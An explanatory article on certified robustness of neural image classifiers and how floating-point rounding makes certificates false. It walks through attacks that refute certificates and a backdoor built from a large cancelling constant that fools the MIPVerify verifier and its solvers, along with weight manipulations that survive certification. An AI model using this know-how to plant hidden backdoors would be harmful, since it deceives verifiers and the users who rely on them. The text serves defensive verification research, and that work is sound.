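# Certified robustness in security-critical systems: what finite-precision hardware requires of certificates

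## Robustness certificates and computer arithmetic

A robustness certificate is a claim, backed by a proof or a calculation, that a classifier's decision is constant within a stated distance of an input. That distance is the certified radius, and the program that issues the certificate is a certifier. Most of the mathematics behind certificates treats inputs, weights and outputs as exact real numbers, but computers round them. The certifier rounds while it calculates the radius and the network rounds while it classifies, so a certificate can be false for the deployed system even if the mathematics behind it is correct. The errors are usually tiny and would be acceptable in most engineering, but they matter here because a single exception anywhere in the certified region refutes the certificate, and an attacker can search for one.

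### Adversarial examples and the case for a guarantee

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. Against AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the changes were too small to notice, and the network labelled every altered image in their demonstration an ostrich. Random noise is far less damaging. Noise that made handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while much smaller adversarial changes left none. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*,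 described such inputs as the result of "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" and attributed their effect to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks.

In security-critical systems, the worst case matters most because an attacker chooses the input. NIST, the US standards institute, lists evasion (changing an input so that a deployed model gets it wrong) among the main attacks on machine learning, and warns that the consequences are more serious in high-stakes domains. One response is to train the network on adversarial examples and then test it against known attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that passing such a test shows only that a specific attack failed to find an adversarial example. Stronger attacks later broke many of the defences that had passed such tests.

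A certificate rules out every attack that stays within the radius, including those nobody has invented yet. Li, Xie and Li (2020) explain in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that a network's true robustness lies between the under-estimate given by certificates and the over-estimate given by attacks. The usual threat model assumes that the adversary knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. The guarantee does not cover changes larger than the radius, and it ensures only that the decision stays constant, not that it is correct. Researchers therefore report verified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified.

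### Soundness, completeness and three kinds of certification

Write f for the classifier, x for the input and ‖·‖ for Euclidean length. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, define a pointwise certificate as a radius R > 0 that is sound and, optionally, complete:

- Sound: for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R, f(x′) = f(x).
- Complete: for every R′ > R, some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R′ has f(x′) ≠ f(x).

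A radius is complete if no larger radius would be sound. Some certifiers instead take a given radius, written ε, and check only whether the decision is constant within it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls such a certifier sound if it never confirms a false property, and complete if it confirms every true one. Unsoundness is the worse failure, because an unsound certifier certifies some inputs even though the network classifies another input within the radius differently. An incomplete certifier only leaves some robust inputs without a certificate.

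Exact certification, sound and complete at once, is easy for a linear classifier with two classes, f(x) = sign(w·x + b). A perturbation δ changes the score w·x + b by w·δ, whose size is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖. The sign therefore cannot flip while ‖δ‖ is smaller than

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

and a step of that length straight towards the decision boundary lands on it. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the score is 20, ‖w‖ is 5 and R is 4; the nearest boundary point is (0.6, 0.8), where the score is exactly zero. There is a small disagreement in the literature about that point. Cohen and colleagues guarantee the decision for perturbations strictly shorter than R and leave the sign of zero undefined, whereas Jin and colleagues include perturbations of length exactly R. In real arithmetic the difference is a thin shell of points. On a computer it is a choice between "<" and "≤" in a line of code,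 and the certifier and the classifier's rule for ties have to agree on it. (Neither 0.6 nor 0.8 has a finite binary expansion, so the boundary point of this example does not exist on an ordinary machine at all.)

Neural networks are harder to certify. A network computes a score for each class and picks the highest; the margin is the winning class's score minus a competing class's score. To certify an input, the certifier must show that every margin stays positive throughout the ball of radius ε, so it needs the smallest value each margin takes there. Li and colleagues note that computing this minimum exactly is NP-complete, and that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a certified radius that is at least a fixed fraction of the true one. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations.

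Conservative certification computes a lower bound on the margin, which makes it sound but incomplete. Bound propagation does this by computing, for each layer of the network, a region that contains every value a perturbed input could produce there. The other common method uses a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes the check, which certifies x if its margin over each competing class exceeds L·ε. With a margin of 2 and L = 4, an ε of 0.3 passes, since the margin can fall by at most 1.2. An ε of 0.6 fails, though the network may well be robust there, because L reflects the steepest change anywhere and the function may be much flatter near x.

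Certification can also be probabilistic. In randomised smoothing, the classifier returns the class that a base network picks most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. The certified radius grows with that class's margin over the others. The certifier estimates this margin by sampling, so each certificate is sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

### How computers round

Computers approximate real numbers with floating-point numbers, which have a sign, a significand (a fixed number of binary digits) and an exponent (the power of two that scales them). The gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two. The sum or product of two floating-point numbers usually falls between two neighbours, so the machine has to round it. IEEE 754, the standard that most processors follow, requires each basic operation to return the exact result rounded once (Boldo, Jeannerod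 and colleagues, 2023, *Floating-point arithmetic*). By default, the result is rounded to the nearest floating-point number, and a tie goes to the neighbour whose significand is even. Programs can also round always up or always down, which is how they compute bounds that are certain to enclose the true value.

The unit roundoff, u, is the largest relative error of one rounded operation. It equals 2^-p with round-to-nearest and a significand of p bits. The computed result of an operation is the true result times (1 + d), where |d| ≤ u.

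| Format | p | u | Smallest positive number | Smallest normal number | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 2^-11 ≈ 4.9 × 10^-4 | 6.0 × 10^-8 | 6.1 × 10^-5 | 65,504 |
| float32 | 24 | 2^-24 ≈ 6.0 × 10^-8 | 1.4 × 10^-45 | 1.2 × 10^-38 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| float64 | 53 | 2^-53 ≈ 1.1 × 10^-16 | 4.9 × 10^-324 | 2.2 × 10^-308 | 1.8 × 10^308 |

The relative bound fails at both ends of the range. A result too large for the format overflows and, under round-to-nearest, becomes infinity. In float16 this happens at values a network could plausibly reach. Subnormal numbers, which are smaller in magnitude than the smallest normal number, have fewer significant digits, so a product or quotient in that range satisfies only an absolute error bound of half the smallest positive number in the format. Some hardware replaces subnormal results with zero, so an error analysis has to account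 for how the target hardware handles them.

Szász and colleagues use a short sum, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, to show that precision can change an answer completely. Evaluated from left to right in float32, the sum is 0, because the float32 numbers just above 2^24 are two apart, so 2^24 + 1 lies halfway between two neighbours and rounds to 2^24. In float64 the intermediate sum is exact and the answer is 1. The order of the terms matters as much, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1 even in float32. Float64 has the same problem at 2^53. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative. A layer of a neural network consists largely of long sums, and parallel hardware splits them up in ways the programmer seldom controls, so the network's output depends partly on the accumulation order (the order in which the machine adds the terms).

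Each of these additions stays within the bound u, as the standard requires, and the damage comes from how the errors combine. Higham gives an example in *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic?*. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but its computed sum stops growing at 7.0859 after 513 terms in float16, and at 15.404 after about two million terms in float32, because each further term is too small to change the total.

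Boldo and colleagues explain that subtracting two nearly equal machine numbers adds no new error, but any error already in them may be very large relative to the small difference. Near a decision boundary, a margin is the difference between two nearly equal scores. Just below 1,000, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so two scores of that size whose true difference is 0.00001 may round to the same number.

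### Real-arithmetic soundness and deployment soundness

A certificate can therefore describe either the network as a function on exact real numbers or the network as it runs in a particular computing environment. The environment consists of everything that determines the numerical result: the number format, rounding, order of operations, libraries, hardware and batch size. A certificate has real-arithmetic soundness if it is true of the first function and deployment soundness if it is true of the second. Szász and colleagues, who call these theoretical and practical soundness, argue that the deployed network is a different mathematical object, and their definition of the deployed problem supports this. The deployed network accepts only inputs that the format can represent, and its weights may be rounded versions of the intended ones. If the accumulation order varies between runs, one input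 can produce different outputs, and a sound certificate has to hold for every possible output.

Soundness for the real-number network and soundness for the network as the hardware computes it do not imply each other. A network might be robust at every representable input and fail only at a real number between two of them, which would be harmless in practice. It is more worrying when the real-number network is robust but the computed one is not. More careful arithmetic in the certifier does not remove this problem, because a certifier that works in exact fractions makes no rounding errors of its own but still proves robustness for the real-number network.

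A function can also lose useful properties when it is computed in floating point. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, so a certifier that propagates intervals would naturally evaluate only the two endpoints. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) plots the float32 version, which sometimes decreases. The Lipschitz property is lost too. Murray observes that rounding can move a network's output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are, so no constant bounds the change in output per unit of change in input.

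### Where finite precision enters

Finite precision enters at four places, and a repair at one does not carry over to the rest.

Even for a linear classifier, the certifier computes the radius with a long sum, a square root and a division, and it rounds at every step. If the computed radius is larger than the true one, the certified region extends past the decision boundary. Jin and colleagues built attacks that search the part of the region beyond the boundary.

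Measuring the size of a perturbation takes another sum of squares and another square root. If the computed length is too small, a perturbation slightly longer than R appears to be within R. An auditor might then record a true certificate as false, and a system that relies on measured distances might treat an input as covered when it is not. Jin and colleagues therefore count their attacks twice, first with the length as ordinary software computes it and then with an upper bound on the true length.

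The third place is the network's execution, which is probably the hardest to specify exactly. *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking neural-network computations across different hardware, lists some causes of variation: sums accumulated in different orders, operations that software fuses into one step, and changes in scheduling. Converting the model can also change its meaning. *TorchLean* (2026), which describes a framework for neural networks in the Lean proof assistant, traces a common route from the training library through an exported file to the certifier, with a risk of such changes at each conversion. The certified network may therefore differ from the one that runs. Boldo and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the arithmetic of specialised machine-learning processors often lacked clear documentation, which made it very difficult to prove anything about programs that run on them.

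The last place where finite precision matters is the sampling of noise, which concerns only randomised smoothing. Cohen and colleagues prove their guarantee for Gaussian noise that can take any real value, but a computer draws from a finite set of values and then rounds again when it adds the noise to the input.

Before a security-critical system relies on a certificate, its users must bound the errors from finite-precision arithmetic in the certifier's calculation, the measurement of distance, and the network's execution. The first two are short computations that the user controls. The network's execution is harder to bound, because the bound has to cover every input in the ball and every environment in which the network may run.

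## Rounding errors in the certifier's own calculation

Rounding can make a certified radius too large even for a linear classifier, where the certifier has little to calculate. For example, if w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (0.5, 1), the score is 1.5 + 4 = 5.5, ‖w‖ is 5, and the certified radius is R = 5.5/5 = 1.1. Every step before the division is exact in both float32 and float64. The division is not, because 1.1 has no finite binary expansion. Both formats round it up, to about 1.1000000238 in float32 and about 1.1 + 9 × 10^-17 in float64. The decision boundary is exactly 1.1 from x, so a ball with the computed radius includes some points on the other side.

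That shell contains inputs that a float32 program can receive. One is x′ ≈ (−0.1599999964, 0.1199999899), whose distance from x is about 1.100000006. Its score is −2^-25, or about −3 × 10^-8, and a float32 classifier computes this value exactly because neither the products nor their sum needs rounding. The true distance is smaller than the stored radius, so x′ refutes the certificate, and the only source of error is the division.

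More precision makes the shell thinner but does not always remove it. For x = (0.5, 1.25) the true radius is 1.3, which float32 rounds down and float64 rounds up, so the float32 certificate is true but the float64 certificate overstates the radius.

### Finding the inputs that refute a certificate

A few lines of arithmetic are enough to find a refuting input when there are two features, but trying every candidate is infeasible when there are hundreds, since a single coordinate can take about 2^17 float64 values between 10 and 10 + 2^-32. Jin and colleagues designed a search that first gets close to the boundary and only then checks individual floating-point values. Their attacker can query the certifier for the radius of any input.

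The search begins with the direction that reaches the decision boundary soonest, which for a linear classifier is the direction of w or its opposite. It takes a step in that direction, equal in length to the computed radius. For each coordinate of the step, it collects the value itself, the two floating-point numbers just above it and the two just below, and combines these at random into thousands of slightly different perturbations. The attack succeeds if one of them stays within the computed radius and changes the decision. Ordinary gradient attacks move too coarsely to find such perturbations, some of which are shorter than the radius only in the 13th decimal place.

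A neural network has a curved or kinked boundary, so the direction is harder to find. The networks in these experiments use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Near any input, such a network is exactly linear as long as no neuron switches between zero and a positive value. The attack sets the outgoing weights of the inactive neurons to zero and multiplies the weight matrices together, which gives the direction in which the target class's score rises fastest relative to the current class's. It then moves the input 10^-5 in that direction and repeats the calculation, because different neurons may now be active.

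Jin and colleagues measure a perturbation in two ways, which they call the weak and the strong threat model. In the weak model, the perturbation's length as computed by ordinary software must be at most R. The strong model instead requires an upper bound on the true length to be at most R. The names refer to how strictly each model constrains the attacker. Only an attack that succeeds under the strong model is certain to refute the certificate, because ordinary software may underestimate the length.

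| Classifier | How the radius was certified | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | Exact formula | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear SVMs on MNIST, highest rate | Exact formula | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden neuron | β-CROWN (bound propagation) | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden neurons | Gurobi (optimisation solver) | 15.83% | not tested |
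| Same size, hidden weights all positive | Gurobi (optimisation solver) | 60.76% | not tested |

All of these rates should be zero. For the random classifiers, Jin and colleagues drew weights, bias and input from the range −1 to 1 and attacked 10,000 models for each number of features up to 100. Each support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained to tell apart one of the 45 pairs of digits in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The attack succeeded on at least one image for 44 of the SVMs in the weak model and for 11 in the strong model, where the highest rate, 0.16%, amounts to about three images. For trained linear models, then, most but not all weak-model successes depend on mismeasured distance.

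On the random classifiers, the weak-model success rate rises with the number of features and levels off near 50% in both float32 and float64. To find out why, Jin and colleagues closely estimated the true radius and compared it with the computed one. The computed radius was too large in about half of the cases, as expected if rounding is equally likely to go up or down. The attack therefore succeeds in nearly every case where the computed radius exceeds the true one.

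The network results need a more cautious reading because the experiment does not isolate rounding in the certifier. The certifiers in those tests only accept or reject a given radius, so the attack found an image that the network classified differently, measured its distance from the original and submitted exactly that distance as the radius. A wrong acceptance could therefore come from rounding in the certifier, in the measurement or in the network's own execution. Two of the three networks were also artificial, one with a single hidden neuron and the other with all-positive weights. The 15.83% figure matters most because it comes from the third network, which was trained in the ordinary way.

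### Why a fixed safety margin fails

Errors in the 13th decimal place suggest an easy repair, which is to subtract a small constant from every radius. Such a constant exists for any one model with a known range of inputs, but it does not carry over to the next model. Murray uses a standard bound on the error of a computed sum of n products:

error ≤ ((1 + u)^n − 1) · (|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|)

The bound holds for any accumulation order. The first factor is close to n·u, so for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image it is about 5 × 10^-5 in float32 and 9 × 10^-14 in float64. The second factor grows with the inputs and the weights, and it can be far larger than the score because positive and negative products cancel in the score but not in the bound. The certifier then divides by ‖w‖, which adds more rounding errors.

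Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier to show how large the error can become. Every input feature is 3.3 × 10^9, every weight is 3.3 × 10^-9 and the bias is 3.3 × 10^9. As the number of features rises towards 1,000, the error in the radius reaches the order of 1,000. They report that an attacker can still find adversarial examples within R − 0.1 for a constructed classifier. In this example, R − 0.1 rounds back to R, because the true radius is more than 3 × 10^16 and neighbouring float64 numbers of that size are at least 4 apart.

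Cameras don't produce pixel values in the billions, so for ordinary images a margin of 0.1 would probably be far larger than the linear formula needs. It might also exceed the radius, and then no input would receive a certificate. A margin that is safe but not excessive has to depend on the number of features, the size of the values and the number format. Working out that margin for each case requires an error analysis, which makes the constant unnecessary.

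### Certifiers that rely on an optimisation solver

Some certifiers rely on a general-purpose solver, and rounding inside the solver can cause far worse errors than a radius that is wrong in its last digits. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) attacked MIPVerify, a certifier that is sound and complete in real arithmetic. MIPVerify rewrites a ReLU network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables (here, those that record which neurons are active) must be whole numbers. It then uses a solver to search the region for an input with a different label. If the solver reports that none exists, MIPVerify certifies the region. But the solver works in floating point, and it rearranges the sums using heuristics that makers of commercial solvers usually keep secret.

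The attack is a network built around one neuron, which computes ω·B − ω + 1. B is the output of an earlier neuron, between 0 and 1, and ω is a very large constant. When B is 1, the correct result is 1. A program that adds the 1 last returns 1, but if ω is larger than 2^53, a float64 program that adds the 1 to −ω first returns 0. The deployed network adds the 1 last, so it agrees with exact arithmetic and assigns one class to inputs below about 0.5 and another to the rest.

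Zombori and colleagues tested 500 variants of the network with each of 17 values of ω, from 2^54 to 2^70. For each combination, they checked whether any valid input had a different label from the input 0.75. Such an input always existed, but all three solvers they tried (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK) wrongly reported every time that there was none.

Zombori and colleagues then used the neuron to build a backdoor into an MNIST classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the network shifts its prediction to the next digit. The certifier was checking changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, which is enough to trigger the backdoor in any image, so every test image had an adversarial example. MIPVerify reported adversarial examples for only 4.38% of the images, the same as for the network without the backdoor. A reviewer would notice weights of 10^17, but when they spread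 the constant over 20 or 50 layers of much smaller weights, the attack still succeeded in more than 90% of cases at the smallest ω and in all cases at larger values.

Zombori and colleagues also defended against the attack by changing every weight at random by up to one part in 10^9. This leaves the network's accuracy unchanged but disrupts the precise cancellation that the attack needs. About half of the altered networks lose the backdoor. In one that kept it, MIPVerify gave the correct answer for 98.3% of the test images. The defence works against one backdoor construction, and they expect that other constructions are possible.

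Other certifiers share MIPVerify's weakness. In preliminary tests, Neurify and nnenum also issued false certificates for the backdoored network. DeepPoly combined with a solver did so for 33 of 980 images, although DeepPoly's developers claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic. ReluVal, which propagates intervals through the network, correctly rejected the simpler network, but its code could not process the backdoored one. Szász and colleagues state that sound certifiers based on bound propagation do not have the solver's weakness. This may not apply to ReluVal, because its code widens intervals by a fixed constant, and Zombori and colleagues think someone could probably design an attack for that too.

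### Rounded interval arithmetic

Jin and colleagues propose a remedy that adapts to each calculation. The program replaces every number with an interval that is certain to contain the exact value. The rules for the basic operations are:

- Addition: [a₁, a₂] + [b₁, b₂] = [a₁ + b₁, a₂ + b₂].
- Subtraction: [a₁, a₂] − [b₁, b₂] = [a₁ − b₂, a₂ − b₁].
- Multiplication: the smallest and the largest of the four products a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₁ and a₂b₂.
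- Division: multiplication by [1/b₂, 1/b₁], provided that [b₁, b₂] does not contain zero.

The program rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up. The example with w = (3, 4) and x = (0.5, 1) goes as follows in float32.

| Quantity | Exact value | Interval in float32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score, 3 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 | 5.5 | [5.5, 5.5] |
| ‖w‖ | 5 | [5, 5] |
| 1/‖w‖ | 0.2 | [0.199999988, 0.200000003] |
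| R | 1.1 | [1.099999905, 1.100000024] |

The certifier returns the lower end, 1.099999905, which is below the true distance to the boundary. The refuting input x′, at a distance of about 1.100000006, now lies outside the certified region. Using the lower end reduces the certified radius by less than a ten-millionth of its value.

A safe lower bound on the radius R needs the lower end of the score and the upper end of the norm, and the division rule combines them correctly. Setting the processor to round everything down would not be enough, because R is the score divided by the norm, and a norm that is too small makes R too large. With w = (1, 1), for example, the norm is √2, and rounding it down increases R.

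Jin and colleagues prove that the method works for any certifier that is sound in real arithmetic and uses only operations that have such interval versions. The proof is by induction, starting from a zero-width interval that contains the exact input. Each operation then turns intervals that contain the exact operands into one that contains the exact result. When the researchers applied the method to the random linear classifiers, their attack's success rate fell to 0% for every number of features in both threat models. However, the proof concerns true distances. In the weak model, an attacker can also exploit software that measures a distance as shorter than it is, so the 0% there is an experimental finding that the proof does not guarantee. A program can rule out this attack too by measuring the distance as an interval and comparing the interval's upper end with the lower end of R.

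Rounding the radius on output can undo all of this. If the certifier rounds 1.099999905 to two decimal places when writing it to a file, the file contains 1.10. A float32 program that reads it back gets 1.1000000238, the radius that failed earlier.

Interval arithmetic can also be too pessimistic, because it treats every appearance of a quantity as independent of the others. If x lies in [1, 2], the subtraction rule gives x − x the interval [−1, 1], even though the answer is always 0. In the formula for a linear classifier, the intervals start with zero width and stay narrow, but a long calculation that reuses wide intervals can produce bounds too loose to certify anything. Jin and colleagues demonstrated interval arithmetic only for linear classifiers and left its use in network certifiers to later work, though Murray notes that one network certifier, PyRAT, uses it. It is little help to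 users of a closed commercial solver, because only the vendor can change the solver's arithmetic.

### Exact fractions

A certifier can also avoid rounding by calculating with fractions. Every finite floating-point number is a fraction, and adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing fractions gives another fraction. In the running example, R is 11/10.

Some square roots, such as √2, cannot be written exactly as fractions. The certifier can often avoid taking roots by comparing squares, since an input at distance d is within the radius R if d² ≤ R², and both squares are fractions. When it needs a root, it can use a fraction that is slightly too large. Heron's method finds such a fraction for √2 by repeatedly replacing a guess y with the average of y and 2/y. Starting from 3/2, it gives 17/12 and then 577/408, and each guess is above √2 and closer to it than the one before.

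The main drawback of exact fractions is that they get longer as the calculation proceeds. Each multiplication can add digits, so later operations take more time and memory, whereas a float64 operation takes the same time and memory whatever its operands are. This hardly matters for the formula of a linear classifier, but it matters a great deal for a Lipschitz-based certifier, which needs the spectral norm of every weight matrix (the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector). Tobler, Syeda and Murray built such a certifier, with a machine-checked proof, and it computes these norms in exact fractions. Murray reports that the computation takes tens of hours for the first layer of a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs with 3,072 input values). A certifier needs to compute the norms only once per model, but must repeat the computation after every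 retraining.

### Float64 with tracked error

Murray's alternative is to run the most compute-intensive part in float64, bound the rounding error at each step and add that bound to the result. The computed spectral norm can be too large but must not be too small, because the certifier multiplies the norms together to get the Lipschitz constant, and a constant that is too small produces false certificates. This rules out power iteration, a common method that approaches the norm from below and so underestimates it even in exact arithmetic.

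One simple upper bound is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Murray found that simple bounds like this overestimate the norm of each hidden layer in these networks by a factor of 4 to 16. Over all the layers, these factors multiply to between 10^4 and 10^10, so no input would receive a certificate.

Gram iteration tightens the Frobenius bound. It starts with the weight matrix M and repeatedly replaces the current matrix A with AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Each replacement squares the spectral norm. After n rounds, the certifier computes the Frobenius norm of the last matrix and takes the square root n times, which gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of M. Each root shrinks any excess. For a matrix with 4 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the spectral norm is 4 and the Frobenius norm is 5. One round lowers the bound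 to 4.285, two rounds to 4.048 and three to 4.002.

In float64, each AᵀA is slightly wrong. In every round, Murray's version therefore does the following:

1. It computes AᵀA in float64 and calculates a bound ξ on the error of that product, using the same kind of bound as for the sum of n products above.
2. It divides the result by a factor c, an upper bound on its Frobenius norm, so that the entries cannot grow until they overflow. It rounds the quotient to float64 and calculates a bound t on the rounding error.
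3. It records the total error of the round, δ = t + ξ/c.

The certifier then works backwards, starting with s, an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of the last matrix. For each round, it replaces s with an upper bound on √(c(s + δ)). The stored matrix differs by at most δ from the one exact arithmetic would have produced in that round, so the exact matrix's norm is at most s + δ. Multiplying by c undoes the scaling, and the square root undoes the squaring. The certifier does these calculations in exact fractions, which is practical because the matrix products account for most of the computation. It also checks that every float64 result is finite and issues no certificate if one is not.

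Computing the norms for the CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds on a laptop. On the three image models for which Murray compared the two methods, the bounds differed from those of the exact-fraction computation by less than four parts in 10^11 per layer, so the faster method's bounds are almost as tight. Switching to float64 cut the time from tens of hours to minutes. The rest of the gain came from starting the iteration with whichever of MᵀM and MMᵀ is smaller, which works because M and Mᵀ have the same spectral norm. This change would also speed up the computation in exact arithmetic. The first layer of this network has 512 outputs and 3,072 inputs, so the smaller matrix is 512 × 512 and the larger is 3,072 × 3,072. After the first round, each product on the smaller matrix takes about 216 times fewer operations.

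Interval arithmetic, exact fractions and tracked errors restore real-arithmetic soundness but cannot guarantee deployment soundness. In the attack on MIPVerify, the deployed network happened to add its terms in the harmless order. If it had added the 1 to ω first, it would have output 0 where exact arithmetic gives 1, and even a certifier with error-free arithmetic would have missed the difference. Murray found that the exact-fraction certifier issued false certificates because of rounding in the network's execution.

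## False certificates caused by rounding in the deployed network

Even a certifier that makes no rounding errors can issue a false certificate for a very simple network. Take a classifier with a single input that adds 2^24 to the input, subtracts 2^24 again, and returns class A if the result is positive and class B otherwise. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel, so the decision boundary lies at 0, and a certifier that works in exact fractions gives the input 2 a certified radius of 2. In float32, however, adding any input between 0 and 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 after rounding, so the final result is 0. The deployed classifier therefore returns B for the input 0.5, which is 1.5 away from the input 2 and so within the certified radius.

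An ordinary trained network has no flaw this crude, but rounding in each of its long sums leaves a small error in the scores. These errors shift the deployed network's decision boundary slightly away from that of the real-number function. A certificate is false if its region crosses the deployed boundary, and an attacker who wants to refute it must find an input in the narrow gap between the two boundaries.

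### Trained networks and a complete certifier

Murray credits the first demonstration to Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They attacked MIPVerify, the complete certifier that Zombori and colleagues fooled with a specially built network, but Jia and Rinard's attacker could choose only the inputs. They trained small convolutional networks to resist adversarial examples and let the attacker change each pixel by at most 0.1 on MNIST (on a scale from 0 to 1) and 2/255, or two intensity levels, on CIFAR-10. Within these limits, 94.63% of the MNIST test images and 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images were provably robust.

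Software libraries contain several programs for the same convolution. These programs arrange the arithmetic differently and so make different rounding errors. Jia and Rinard tested five from the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch. When they changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, the scores jumped irregularly. No neuron switched on or off, so the jumps came from accumulated rounding error.

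A randomly chosen certified image is usually of no use to the attacker, because its smallest margin over the permitted region is far larger than the jumps caused by rounding. Jia and Rinard therefore darkened each image until MIPVerify only just certified it. Such a borderline image exists for any network that classifies some input robustly and does not give every input the same label, because the smallest margin changes continuously with the image and so takes every small positive value between a robust image and one with a different label. Jia and Rinard then used MIPVerify to find the point in the region where the margin was smallest. They made random changes of at most 2 × 10^-7 per pixel around that point and kept those that lowered the margin the deployed network computed.

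Tests that started from 32 certified images in each dataset refuted the certificate in 82 of the 320 combinations of image and program.

| Convolution program | Hardware | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR-10, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | CPU | 2 | 16 |
| PyTorch default | CPU | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication | GPU | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication | GPU | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd (faster, with larger errors) | GPU | 7 | 25 |

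The rate would probably have been higher with a faster solver, since some attempts failed because the solver ran out of time before getting close enough to the boundary. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where the located point had a computed margin below 8.3 × 10^-7. In 18 of those cases, the deployed network already misclassified the point before any random changes.

Some of the 82 may be due to the certifier, though. MIPVerify's solver also makes numerical errors, and Jia and Rinard allowed 3 × 10^-6 for them in one step of the search, which is larger than many of the margins. But all five programs had the same certificates, so solver errors can hardly explain why the CIFAR-10 count ranges from 6 to 25 among them.

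Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, a conservative certifier based on bound propagation, on the MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals but none of the borderline versions, because its bounds were too loose to certify images so close to the boundary. To refute a CROWN certificate, they had to design the network as well. They used a neuron that in exact arithmetic only just stays at zero throughout the region, so rounding can switch it on. CROWN certified this network, but they found inputs that refuted the certificate for all five programs.

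### Counterexamples to a formally verified certifier

The CROWN tests left open whether a conservative certifier could issue false certificates for an ordinary network. Murray answered this using Tobler, Syeda and Murray's exact-fraction certifier, which compares L·ε with the margins that the deployed network computes. The certifier's proof is machine-checked, so neither rounding nor a programming error in the certifier plausibly explains his results. He tested three networks with eight to twelve hidden layers, which classify MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST.

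Murray first ran the search without fixing the radius in advance. The search starts at a test image, finds a nearby point with a different label, and closes in on the boundary between the two. It stops closing in when it has a point on each side and the certifier accepts one of them at a radius equal to the distance between them. It then moves the certified point outwards as long as the certificate covers the other point, to make the radius as large as possible. The search produced 30 counterexamples for each network in each of float16, float32 and float64, and Murray confirmed them all using exact fractions.

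In float32, these false certificates have radii from about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6. They show that the certifier lacks deployment soundness even for naturally trained networks, but their practical importance is less clear. Neighbouring intensity levels in an ordinary image file are 1/255, or about 0.004, apart, so two different images stored this way cannot be as close together as these pairs are. The radii are far larger in float16, where the rounding is coarser and the deployed weights are rounded copies of the trained ones.

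Murray therefore ran another search on these networks at their standard radii, which are at least 70,000 times larger than the float32 radii above. The search starts from a certified test image and follows the gradient towards a different class for 200 steps, with five restarts, staying inside the certified ball. At each step it rounds the current point to an image with 8-bit pixel values and classifies that image in float32. The search did not refute any certificates on the naturally trained networks.

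The result changed when Murray assumed an adversary who controls the weights. He altered the three networks' parameters with almost no effect on their accuracy, and the same search then refuted certificates for ordinary test images.

| Dataset | Radius ε | Certificates refuted, natural network | Certificates refuted, manipulated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0 | 24 of 9,549 (0.25%) |
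| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

These figures are minimums, because the search can miss images that refute a certificate. Every image it found is a valid 8-bit picture within the certified radius, so an attacker could submit it to a real system as a file.

The cause is the same as in the example with 2^24. The manipulated networks carry large values through part of the calculation, and in exact arithmetic these values cancel. Their size does not affect the Lipschitz constant, so the certifier's calculation looks normal. In float32, a large value uses up most of the 24 binary digits, and rounding removes the low-order digits in which the classes differ. The later cancellation removes the large values but leaves the rounding errors. Near 100,000, float32 numbers are about 0.008 apart. If a program adds 100,000 to scores of 0.300 and 0.299 and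 then subtracts it, both come out as 0.297. Accuracy hardly drops, presumably because most images have margins well above errors of this kind.

### Does conservatism absorb the rounding?

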